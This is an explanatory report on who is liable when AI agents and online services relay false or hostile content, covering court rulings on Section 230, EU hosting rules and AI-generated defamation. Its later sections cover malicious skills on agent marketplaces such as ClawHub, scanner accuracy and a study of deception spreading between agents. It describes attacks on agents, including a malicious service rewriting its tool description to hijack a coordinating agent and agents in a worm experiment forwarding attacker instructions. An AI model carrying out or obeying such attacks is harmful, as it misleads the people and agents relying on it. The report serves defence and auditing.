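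Losing an exemption doesn't make a service liable. The claimant still has to prove a wrong under some other law.

### A host that had to check first

In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace. The advertisement falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but another reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host.

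The Court of Justice of the EU, in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), held that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's personal data and so had its own duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. A user had placed the advertisement, but it reached the public only through the marketplace. The operator therefore has to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. The hosting exemption does not remove these duties.

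Russmedia wrote none of the content and reacted quickly, but it still had a duty to check anything before passing it on. The agents on Microsoft's platform could post on a public forum, and Bob had details of its user's disability. If another agent had posted those details there, the forum's operator might have had a similar duty, though it's unclear how far the ruling extends beyond advertisements. The ruling also covers only personal data, so a company could not use it to stop lies about its own business.

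### Repeating a libel in American law

Under traditional American defamation law, a person who repeats a false and damaging statement is as liable as the person who first made it, even if they add "a customer told me". A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or should have known that the material was defamatory.

Some courts also protect neutral reporting. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court protected a newspaper that had reported a conservation group's accusations against several scientists. The defence required a responsible and prominent accuser, targets who were public figures, and an accurate and impartial report. Other courts, including Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in 2004, have rejected it.

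Early online services did not fit these categories well. In 1991 a New York court treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared in its forums. Four years later another New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards. Under these rulings, a service could increase its legal risk by trying to remove harmful posts.

### Section 230 and the missing "not"

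Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service or any of its users as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protects even a service that knows about the content, because a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that distributor liability is a form of publisher liability, and most courts have followed that ruling.

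The protection remains broad. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected claims against Meta that third parties' Facebook posts had incited violence against Rohingya villagers in Myanmar, as Mealey's reports in *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026). A Delaware court had also dismissed claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple over messages between a child and the man who later assaulted her, according to Mealey's *Delaware Judge Tosses Suit Against Snap, Verizon, Apple* (2025).

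A service loses the protection if it was partly responsible for creating or developing the content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit interpreted "developing" as contributing materially to what makes the content unlawful. The website required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. It lost protection for those questions and answers but kept it for what users wrote in an open-ended comment box.

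The judges also considered an editor who deletes "not" from the sentence "[name] did not steal the artwork". That editor loses protection because the deletion makes an innocent message libellous, while an editor who corrects the spelling stays protected. Whether the change created the harm matters more than how many words changed. A summariser that drops "a customer says" from an accusation is closer to the editor who deletes "not".

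In an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the operator of an email newsletter received a message accusing a lawyer of owning stolen art, made small edits and sent it to his subscribers. The court held that neither the edits nor his decision to publish the message made him its author. But the sender said he had never meant it for publication, so the operator was protected only if he could reasonably have thought otherwise. An agent that forwards a private email unchanged to a public list could fail that test.

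### When the carrier knows

Section 230 does not cover copyright, for which the US Supreme Court has set a separate rule. Music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally, and on 25 March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox. Contributory infringement now requires intent, which a claimant can prove only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses (Stanford, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that other grounds for liability should remain available (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v.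 Sony Music*, 2026).

A relay that knowingly passes on unlawful content without changing it therefore faces different results under different rules:

| Rule | Effect of knowing |
|---|---|
| EU mere conduit | None, unless it deliberately helps the sender break the law |
| EU hosting | It loses the exemption unless it removes the content quickly |
| Traditional US distributor rule | It can be liable |
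| Section 230 | None, in most courts |
| US contributory copyright infringement | Not enough without inducement or a tailored service |

In many American cases, then, a log entry showing that an agent recognised an attack before forwarding it would not affect the provider's liability.

### Ads that a platform helped to write

In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued Meta over fraudulent Facebook ads that used his likeness. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because Meta's advertising tools might have contributed to the content of the ads.

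In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the same court applied this to text written by AI. Fraudsters had used ads to draw people into groups that promoted a Chinese penny stock. One ad appeared to show the businessman Kevin O'Leary, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The victims alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had turned the fraudsters' ideas into false text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers" but called its wording "still the creation of Meta", as quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

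On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread such ads. He considered the algorithms neutral because the fraudsters alone decided what the ads would say.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, point out that Seeborg did not need to treat Meta as the ads' creator. He could have denied protection because Meta had plausibly contributed to them. Under that narrower approach, a tool that only corrected the fraudsters' grammar might keep its protection, since the grammar is not what makes the ads false.

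The victims still lost, because on 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a securities law that bars many group claims under state law over false statements connected with share purchases. The victims had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, but that argument brought their claims under the securities law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. No court has found Meta liable for the ads, so *Bouck* shows only how one judge would treat AI-written text when a defendant relies on Section 230.

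Seeborg also thought that even a quick look at the ads would have raised suspicion. Meta replied that software had reviewed them, but he rejected this excuse because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that the judge gave too little thought to when a machine "knows" something. The question matters for agents too, because both the EU hosting exemption and the distributor rule depend on knowledge. If an agent flagged a message as fraudulent and forwarded it anyway, Seeborg's reasoning would count against the provider even if no employee had read the log.

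Higher courts may be slow to settle these points. After a trial court refused Meta Section 230 protection, the company tried to appeal immediately, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed those attempts in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

### Choosing who sees it

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok had recommended a video of a choking "challenge", without altering it, to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died attempting it. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims based on the recommendation. The Supreme Court had recently described platforms' curated feeds as expressive activity, and the Third Circuit reasoned that a recommendation is therefore TikTok's own speech, even when someone else made the video. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found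 the video by searching for it.

Most appeals courts that have considered the question disagree. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits have protected services that used algorithms to recommend users' content, and in *Suddeth* Seeborg followed the Ninth Circuit. Section 230 may therefore protect an agent's choice of recipients in California but not in Pennsylvania.

### Chatbots and search summaries

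In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and what he already knew. It also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to think this particular output would be false.

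Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has done better so far against Google. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), on 24 July. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments, which concerned damages, whether anyone else had seen the statements, and actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is).

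The ruling is weak evidence of how the case will end, because under Delaware's rules a claim only has to be possible at this stage. Adams even accepted, for now, the AI's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Starbuck's better evidence may be two letters he sent to Google's lawyers before any of the 22 statements appeared. A public figure must show that responsible people at the company acted with actual malice, and letters can prove that those people knew about a problem. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta.

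Another American claimant, the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric, has evidence of lost business. It sued Google after customers cancelled contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the customers had read in Google's search results that Wolf River had settled a case with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, but no such case existed.

#### The Munich ruling

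German courts have gone further. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating false claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Google's search box suggested searching for one company's name with the German word for "scam", and the AI Overview for that search answered yes and described subscription traps. It had mixed up the publishers with unrelated businesses. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

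German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm, from an indirect one, who contributes to it. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that an ordinary search engine is an indirect interferer and becomes liable only after somebody points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated Google as a direct interferer because the overview organised the material in its own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. For the same reason, Google could not use the hosting exemption.

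Google argued that readers could see the links and knew they should check AI answers. The judges replied that the overview read as a complete answer, and that a reader's chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. They also noted that Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting their authors. An investigator uses the same check to test whether a relay distorts messages.

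Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached broadly similar conclusions under various laws, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear an appeal in the Hamm case. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a further injunction from a court in Aachen. Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He complained the day he learned of it, but Google took no action.

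### Is the output the provider's own speech?

The case for treating AI output as the provider's speech is strongest when the claim appears in no source. The publishers in Munich could not have sued the law firm, which had written nothing about them, so if Google had not been answerable either, they would have had nobody to sue. The provider also chooses the model and controls how it works. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

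Providers can answer that their models work from other people's material at a user's request, and that no employee chose the words. A provider can't check every answer in advance, and strict liability might lead it to refuse harmless questions about real people, just as an email provider liable for every fraud would block too much mail. This defence is more convincing when a summary accurately repeats a false article. The victim can then sue the article's author, and removing the article may also correct the summary.

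The Munich court did not fully settle that second situation. Its decision rested mainly on claims that were not in the sources, though it also thought that rewording and organising the material counted. Because the publishers had complained, the court did not decide whether a duty to check should begin only after a complaint. Goldman similarly suggests that Section 230 could still protect a model that repeats material word for word, but not one that produces something new.

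A court can treat output as the provider's own speech without making the provider pay damages. The Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, which German law allows without proof of fault. Starbuck wants damages, so he has to prove what people at Google knew. This difference in remedies partly explains why warnings to users helped OpenAI in Georgia but not Google in Munich. It also makes a middle position workable, in which a provider must correct false output once it learns of it but pays damages only if it was at fault.

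The Third Circuit held TikTok answerable for its recommendations because the Supreme Court had treated such choices as expression. By the same logic, a company that accepts its chatbot's output as its own speech might also claim constitutional protection for it. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a Florida federal judge declined to treat the output of the company's chatbots as protected speech. The Munich court attributed the overviews to Google but denied them free-speech protection, according to ASIS International.

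Congress could decide whether Section 230 protects generative AI. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing that protection from claims involving generative AI, but their bill lapsed. Two later bills are broader. A September 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley would let people sue AI developers under product liability law, and a December 2025 bill from Durbin and Lindsey Graham would repeal Section 230 after two years. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

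### One accusation, three agents

Suppose a stranger sends the message "A former guest says that Marlow Catering gave 30 people food poisoning." The accusation is false. Three agents, each provided by a different company, handle the message. The forwarding agent sends the exact text to the address the stranger gave. The summarising agent writes "Marlow Catering gave 30 people food poisoning." The distributing agent keeps the text unchanged but picks 40 event planners to receive it.

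| Test | Forwarding agent | Summarising agent | Distributing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU mere conduit | Exempt | Not exempt: it changed the information | Not exempt: it chose the receivers |
| EU hosting, if the agent also stores the message | Exempt until the provider knows it is illegal | Probably not exempt, because the summary is the provider's own text | Exempt unless its role gives it knowledge or control |
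| US defamation law without Section 230 | Liable only if the provider knew or should have known | Liable for repeating the accusation, if the provider was at fault | Unclear: bookshops choose their stock and are distributors, but newspapers choose readers' letters and are publishers |
| Section 230 | Protected if the message seemed meant for passing on | Probably not protected, because it turned a report into a fact | Protected in most courts, but probably not in the Third Circuit |

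The forwarding agent's EU conduit exemption depends on who started the transmission. If the agent read the message in Helen's inbox and decided on its own to warn her clients, it started the transmission and chose the receivers. The agents in Microsoft's worm experiment did the same when each picked the next recipient. Their providers would fall outside the exemption even though an attacker had written the instructions.

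Whether the hosting exemption covers the distributing agent depends on how active its role is. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that eBay could lose the exemption by helping sellers to improve or promote their offers. In 2021 it held that automatically recommending videos did not by itself show that YouTube knew which of them were illegal. The distributing agent looks more like YouTube if it matches messages to interested readers, and more like eBay if it recommends this accusation because planners will find it alarming.

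Keeping the words "a former guest says" in the agent's summary would strengthen the provider's position under Section 230, because the accusation would be no more certain than the original. The attribution would not help under the traditional rule on repeating a libel. The neutral reporting defence would not apply either, since an anonymous guest is not a prominent accuser and a local caterer is probably not a public figure.

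### Who owes Helen £4,000

Helen's loss came from a payment, so rules about defamation and illegal posts may not decide her case. Since she can't reach the stranger, she could make a claim against the scheduling agent's vendor. She would have to rely on the contract, which may limit the vendor's liability, or show that the vendor was careless.

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to pay for a careless statement by its chatbot, which wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It did not expect the customer to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. Helen's case is harder because the misleading statement came from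 an agent working for her own firm.

If Helen's firm is in Britain, she may have a better claim against the sending and receiving payment firms, intermediaries that wrote nothing. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making certain bank transfers. The two firms normally split the cost equally, which gives both a reason to look for fraud, broadly in line with the cheapest-preventer argument. But the rules assume that a fraudster deceived a person into authorising the payment. In Helen's case he deceived two agents, and her bank could argue that nobody authorised by her was tricked.

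## Rating components across an agent marketplace

Helen only has to judge the components her own firm uses, but a marketplace operator judges them for thousands of users at once. A wrong decision can leave a malicious component available to everyone or remove an honest one that people rely on.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early in the year. ClawHub mainly offers skills, which are folders of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts for it to run. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 listed skills in March and 65,175 in June.

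Koi, the firm that exposed postmark-mcp, audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824. By 5 February the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that this was easy because a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Removing listings one at a time did not keep up. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's own software. The original disappeared on 3 February, but a variant was still available and had nearly 100 installations.

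A later campaign shows why an operator should judge the file and the publisher separately. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that on 26 November, 487 public GitHub repositories still carried one malicious kit. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of another repository), and 20 belonged to real developers whose repositories the attacker had changed with a stolen access token. Those developers had written no malicious code, and the people who made the forks may not have known what they were copying, but every copy was dangerous to install. An operator should therefore remove the kit everywhere but ban a publisher only if there is separate evidence against them.

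### What registries check

By November 2026, ClawHub's audits combined three checks, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. A.I.G, from Tencent, looks for known vulnerability patterns. ClawScan, the marketplace's own review system, then compares what the skill does with what its description discloses. A finished audit gives a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has, so a skill that publishes posts may get "Review" and "Medium" even if nothing is wrong with it.

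Other marketplaces leave more of the checking to users. Anthropic began scanning add-ons for Claude in August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills hosted in other people's GitHub repositories. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 such skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories. A stranger could have taken over the repositories' old names and replaced the skills.

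The official registry of MCP tool servers has a similar weakness. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 72,606 version records and found that none contained the tool definitions, the descriptions that tell a model what each tool does. A developer can therefore change them without leaving a trace in the registry. The paper also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a user can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

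A check at publication can soon go out of date, because a component may change afterward. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and added malicious code to the clones later. A rating should name the version and host it covers, and expire when either changes.

### What a flag is worth

On 31 May 2026, ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared the three scanners used for those ratings at the time. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. The skills rated suspicious included a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not properly disclosed that commands could also arrive through Telegram. "Suspicious" on ClawHub means that somebody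 should inspect the skill before trusting it, and an operator who removed every skill with that label would have removed more than a third of the marketplace.

To measure accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results.

| Scanner | Flags the reviewers agreed with (%) | Skills needing a flag that it caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67 | 61 |
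| Code patterns | 75 | 22 |
| VirusTotal (antivirus engines) | 51 | 25 |

The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures describe a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace.

Holzbauer and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them, and only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. But Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged anything that deserved a human look, while Holzbauer and colleagues counted only cases where the project itself seemed suspicious. Their sample also left out ClawHub. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and found all of them benign, but with so few checked, up to about 15% could still be bad. A benign-looking project is also weak evidence that a skill is safe when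 an attacker has broken into the project, as happened to the 20 developers.

### Ten malicious servers in a thousand

A scan of published files would have found nothing wrong with GitHub's tool server, because the hostile GitHub issue was not in the server's code. An operator could instead flag every server that sends hostile content to an agent, but this would also flag honest relays.

In an invented example, a marketplace has 1,000 servers. Ten are malicious, and 20 honest ones have relayed a hostile item. The scan flags nine of the malicious servers and all 20 relays. The operator then reruns each flagged server with the suspect input and with a clean one. This test clears 18 of the 20 relays but also wrongly clears one malicious server.

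| Stage | Malicious servers flagged | Honest relays flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the scan | 9 | 20 | 9 ÷ 29 = 31% |
| After the follow-up test | 8 | 2 | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |

The scan wrongly flags only 20 of 990 honest servers, or 2%, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong because honest servers are so much more common than malicious ones. The follow-up test spares 18 honest publishers but leaves one more malicious server in the marketplace. An operator could reasonably restrict all 29 flagged servers while testing them and remove only the ten that fail.

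The 80% also depends on how many honest servers relay something hostile. If a large fraud campaign reaches 200 honest servers the next month and the error rates stay the same, the scan flags 209 servers, and only about 4% of them are malicious. The follow-up test narrows these to eight malicious servers and 20 honest ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct.

### Following a deception from agent to agent

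Testing one server at a time may not be enough when several agents handled the harmful item. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much an auditor benefits from seeing records that connect the agents.

Researchers built 975 pairs of business tasks, each with a malicious and a benign version that share the same goal, agents, tools and starting data. In the malicious version, a single participant changes something it is normally allowed to control. For example, a coordinating agent needs to know whether a batch of payments has approval, and a malicious service rewrites its own description so that the coordinator chooses it to provide that information. The payment agent may then accept a false answer and prepare the batch, or check the evidence and hold the batch.

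The tasks cover 13 kinds of deception in five areas of business. They run on three systems that agents use to communicate: Agent2Agent; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which has no central coordinator; and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which has one. Running the tasks with three models produced 2,925 pairs of runs.

Liu and colleagues tracked each deception through six stages: entering the system, reaching its target, influencing an agent that uses it, passing to another agent or stage, changing a decision, and changing the outcome. A deception can fail at any stage. With GLM-5.2 on ANP, false content passed the first stage in 97% of runs but changed the outcome in only 7% of those. With GPT-5.6 Terra on BCS, attacks on message routing passed the first stage in 48% of runs and changed the outcome in all of those. A marketplace that measured only the first stage would rate the false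 content as more dangerous, though the routing attacks changed the outcome about seven times as often.

#### The audit score

For the runs that ended in harm, a language model read the records and named the agents it held responsible. It saw each run once with the logs that the communication system normally keeps, and once with added records of which agent was chosen, who received the message, who used it and what changed as a result. Each answer got a score:

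F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of the named agents that were culprits, and R is the share of the culprits that the model named. Audit-F1 is the average of these scores.

| System | Ordinary logs (%) | With cross-agent records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| ANP | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| BCS | 69.0 | 92.6 |
| Average | 29.7 | 95.5 |

The runs, the model and its instructions stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that missing records caused most of the failures. ANP's ordinary logs recorded who called whom but not which agent relied on the answer. BCS did better because its central server already kept much of the history.

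The score is much less informative about false accusations. If one agent is guilty and the model names it along with an innocent one, P is 1/2 and R is 1, so the answer still scores 67%. Accusing only an innocent agent scores zero, but an auditor who said the evidence was unclear and named nobody would normally score zero too.

Every scored run also had a culprit among the participants. Liu and colleagues had a benign version of each task but did not use it to measure how often the model accused someone when no one had misbehaved. They also excluded collusion and stolen credentials. The 95.5% therefore doesn't measure how well an auditor would clear an honest server that had fetched a stranger's text, which is the problem posed by the 20 relays. It also comes from a controlled environment where one team held all the records, while a marketplace would have to get them from competing companies.

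#### Restricting use instead of blocking

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether an item has the authority for an agent's intended use. On the finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced the share of attacks that passed the first boundary from 86.1% to 53.8%. Of those that passed, the share that changed the outcome fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. The share of pairs completed also fell, from about 99.8% to 95.1% overall and to 76.7% in the worst category.

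False content on ANP still got through 93% of the time, but it never changed an outcome. The guard can let an agent read an item as data without letting the item authorise an action. An operator can likewise keep a doubtful component available for reading but withdraw its power to make payments or change files.

### Three error rates

An evaluator who publishes only one score hides the choice between missing attackers and blaming relays. Three separate rates would show it:

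- **Sources missed:** malicious components that the evaluator failed to identify, divided by all malicious components.
- **Conduits wrongly blamed:** honest relays that the evaluator called sources, divided by all honest relays tested.
- **Cases left undecided:** flagged components without a verdict, divided by all flagged components.

In the example, the evaluator missed two of ten sources (20%), blamed two of 20 conduits (10%) and left nothing undecided. Because the samples are small, the 95% ranges are wide, at about 6% to 51% for missed sources and 3% to 30% for blamed conduits, so the evaluator should publish the counts along with the rates.

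*VIPER-MCP* (2026) already reports separate error rates for tool servers with and without known vulnerabilities. A marketplace's test set also needs honest servers that have relayed hostile content. Ordinary harmless servers are too easy to identify as harmless, and a rating method could score very well on them while wrongly blaming every honest server that relayed hostile content.

The third rate matters because evaluators often count undecided cases in the other two. Suppose the follow-up test had reached no verdict on one of the eight malicious servers it caught and on four of the 18 relays it cleared. Counting all five as malicious would raise the share of conduits blamed from 10% to 30%, while counting them as innocent would raise the share of sources missed from 20% to 30%. When Kraishan checked 294 scanner findings by hand, he counted the undecidable ones as false alarms, which gave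 the scanner a precision of 56%. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) likewise counts a report as false if a sandbox test does not confirm it. This rule is cautious for estimating how common vulnerabilities are, but an operator who applied it to listings would clear components that nobody had managed to check.

The first rate is the hardest to measure because it requires looking at components that nobody flagged. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, but this is a minimum because the researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. An evaluator can estimate the rate more accurately by hiding known malicious components in a private copy of the marketplace and by checking a random sample of unflagged listings.

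### Acting on a finding, and undoing it

| Finding | Action | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher is the source | Remove every version, suspend the publisher and tell everyone who installed the component | A successful appeal |
| An attacker took over the publisher's account | Remove the altered versions and freeze new releases | The owner regains control and a clean version passes |
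| Faithful conduit with no duty to check | Keep the listing, state that it returns strangers' text, and block the hostile item | Nothing to end |
| Careless relay, or a conduit that drops warnings | Show a warning and set a deadline for a fix | The new version passes the same test |
| Infected agent | Pause it while its operator clears its memory | It passes a retest |
| Undecided | Limit its permissions and set a date for review | The review reaches a verdict |

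ClawHub already does some of this. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that moderators can hide a listing during a review and restore it if the flag was a false positive. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. It warns those who reach a threshold and may automatically act against accounts still above it after a deadline. An operator with such a system should not count faithfully relayed content against a publisher.

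In May 2026, OpenClaw told owners they could request a rescan if they thought a flag was wrong, and that some could appeal. The November guidance tells publishers whose version was labeled malicious to download the scan results, fix the listing and upload a new version. It offers an appeal form to people locked out by a ban. Fixing the listing is good advice for a careless developer, but an honest relay may have nothing to fix.

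A relay should be able to appeal by showing what it received. A person or test that played no part in the original decision should review the case, because rerunning the same scanner would probably repeat any mistake. The publisher also needs to see the evidence, although an attacker could use detailed scan results to design a version that passes. One compromise is to show the passage or behaviour that caused the flag while keeping the detection rule private.

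Successful appeals also help the operator estimate how many conduits it has wrongly blamed. The estimate will be too low, because some honest publishers will leave the marketplace without appealing.
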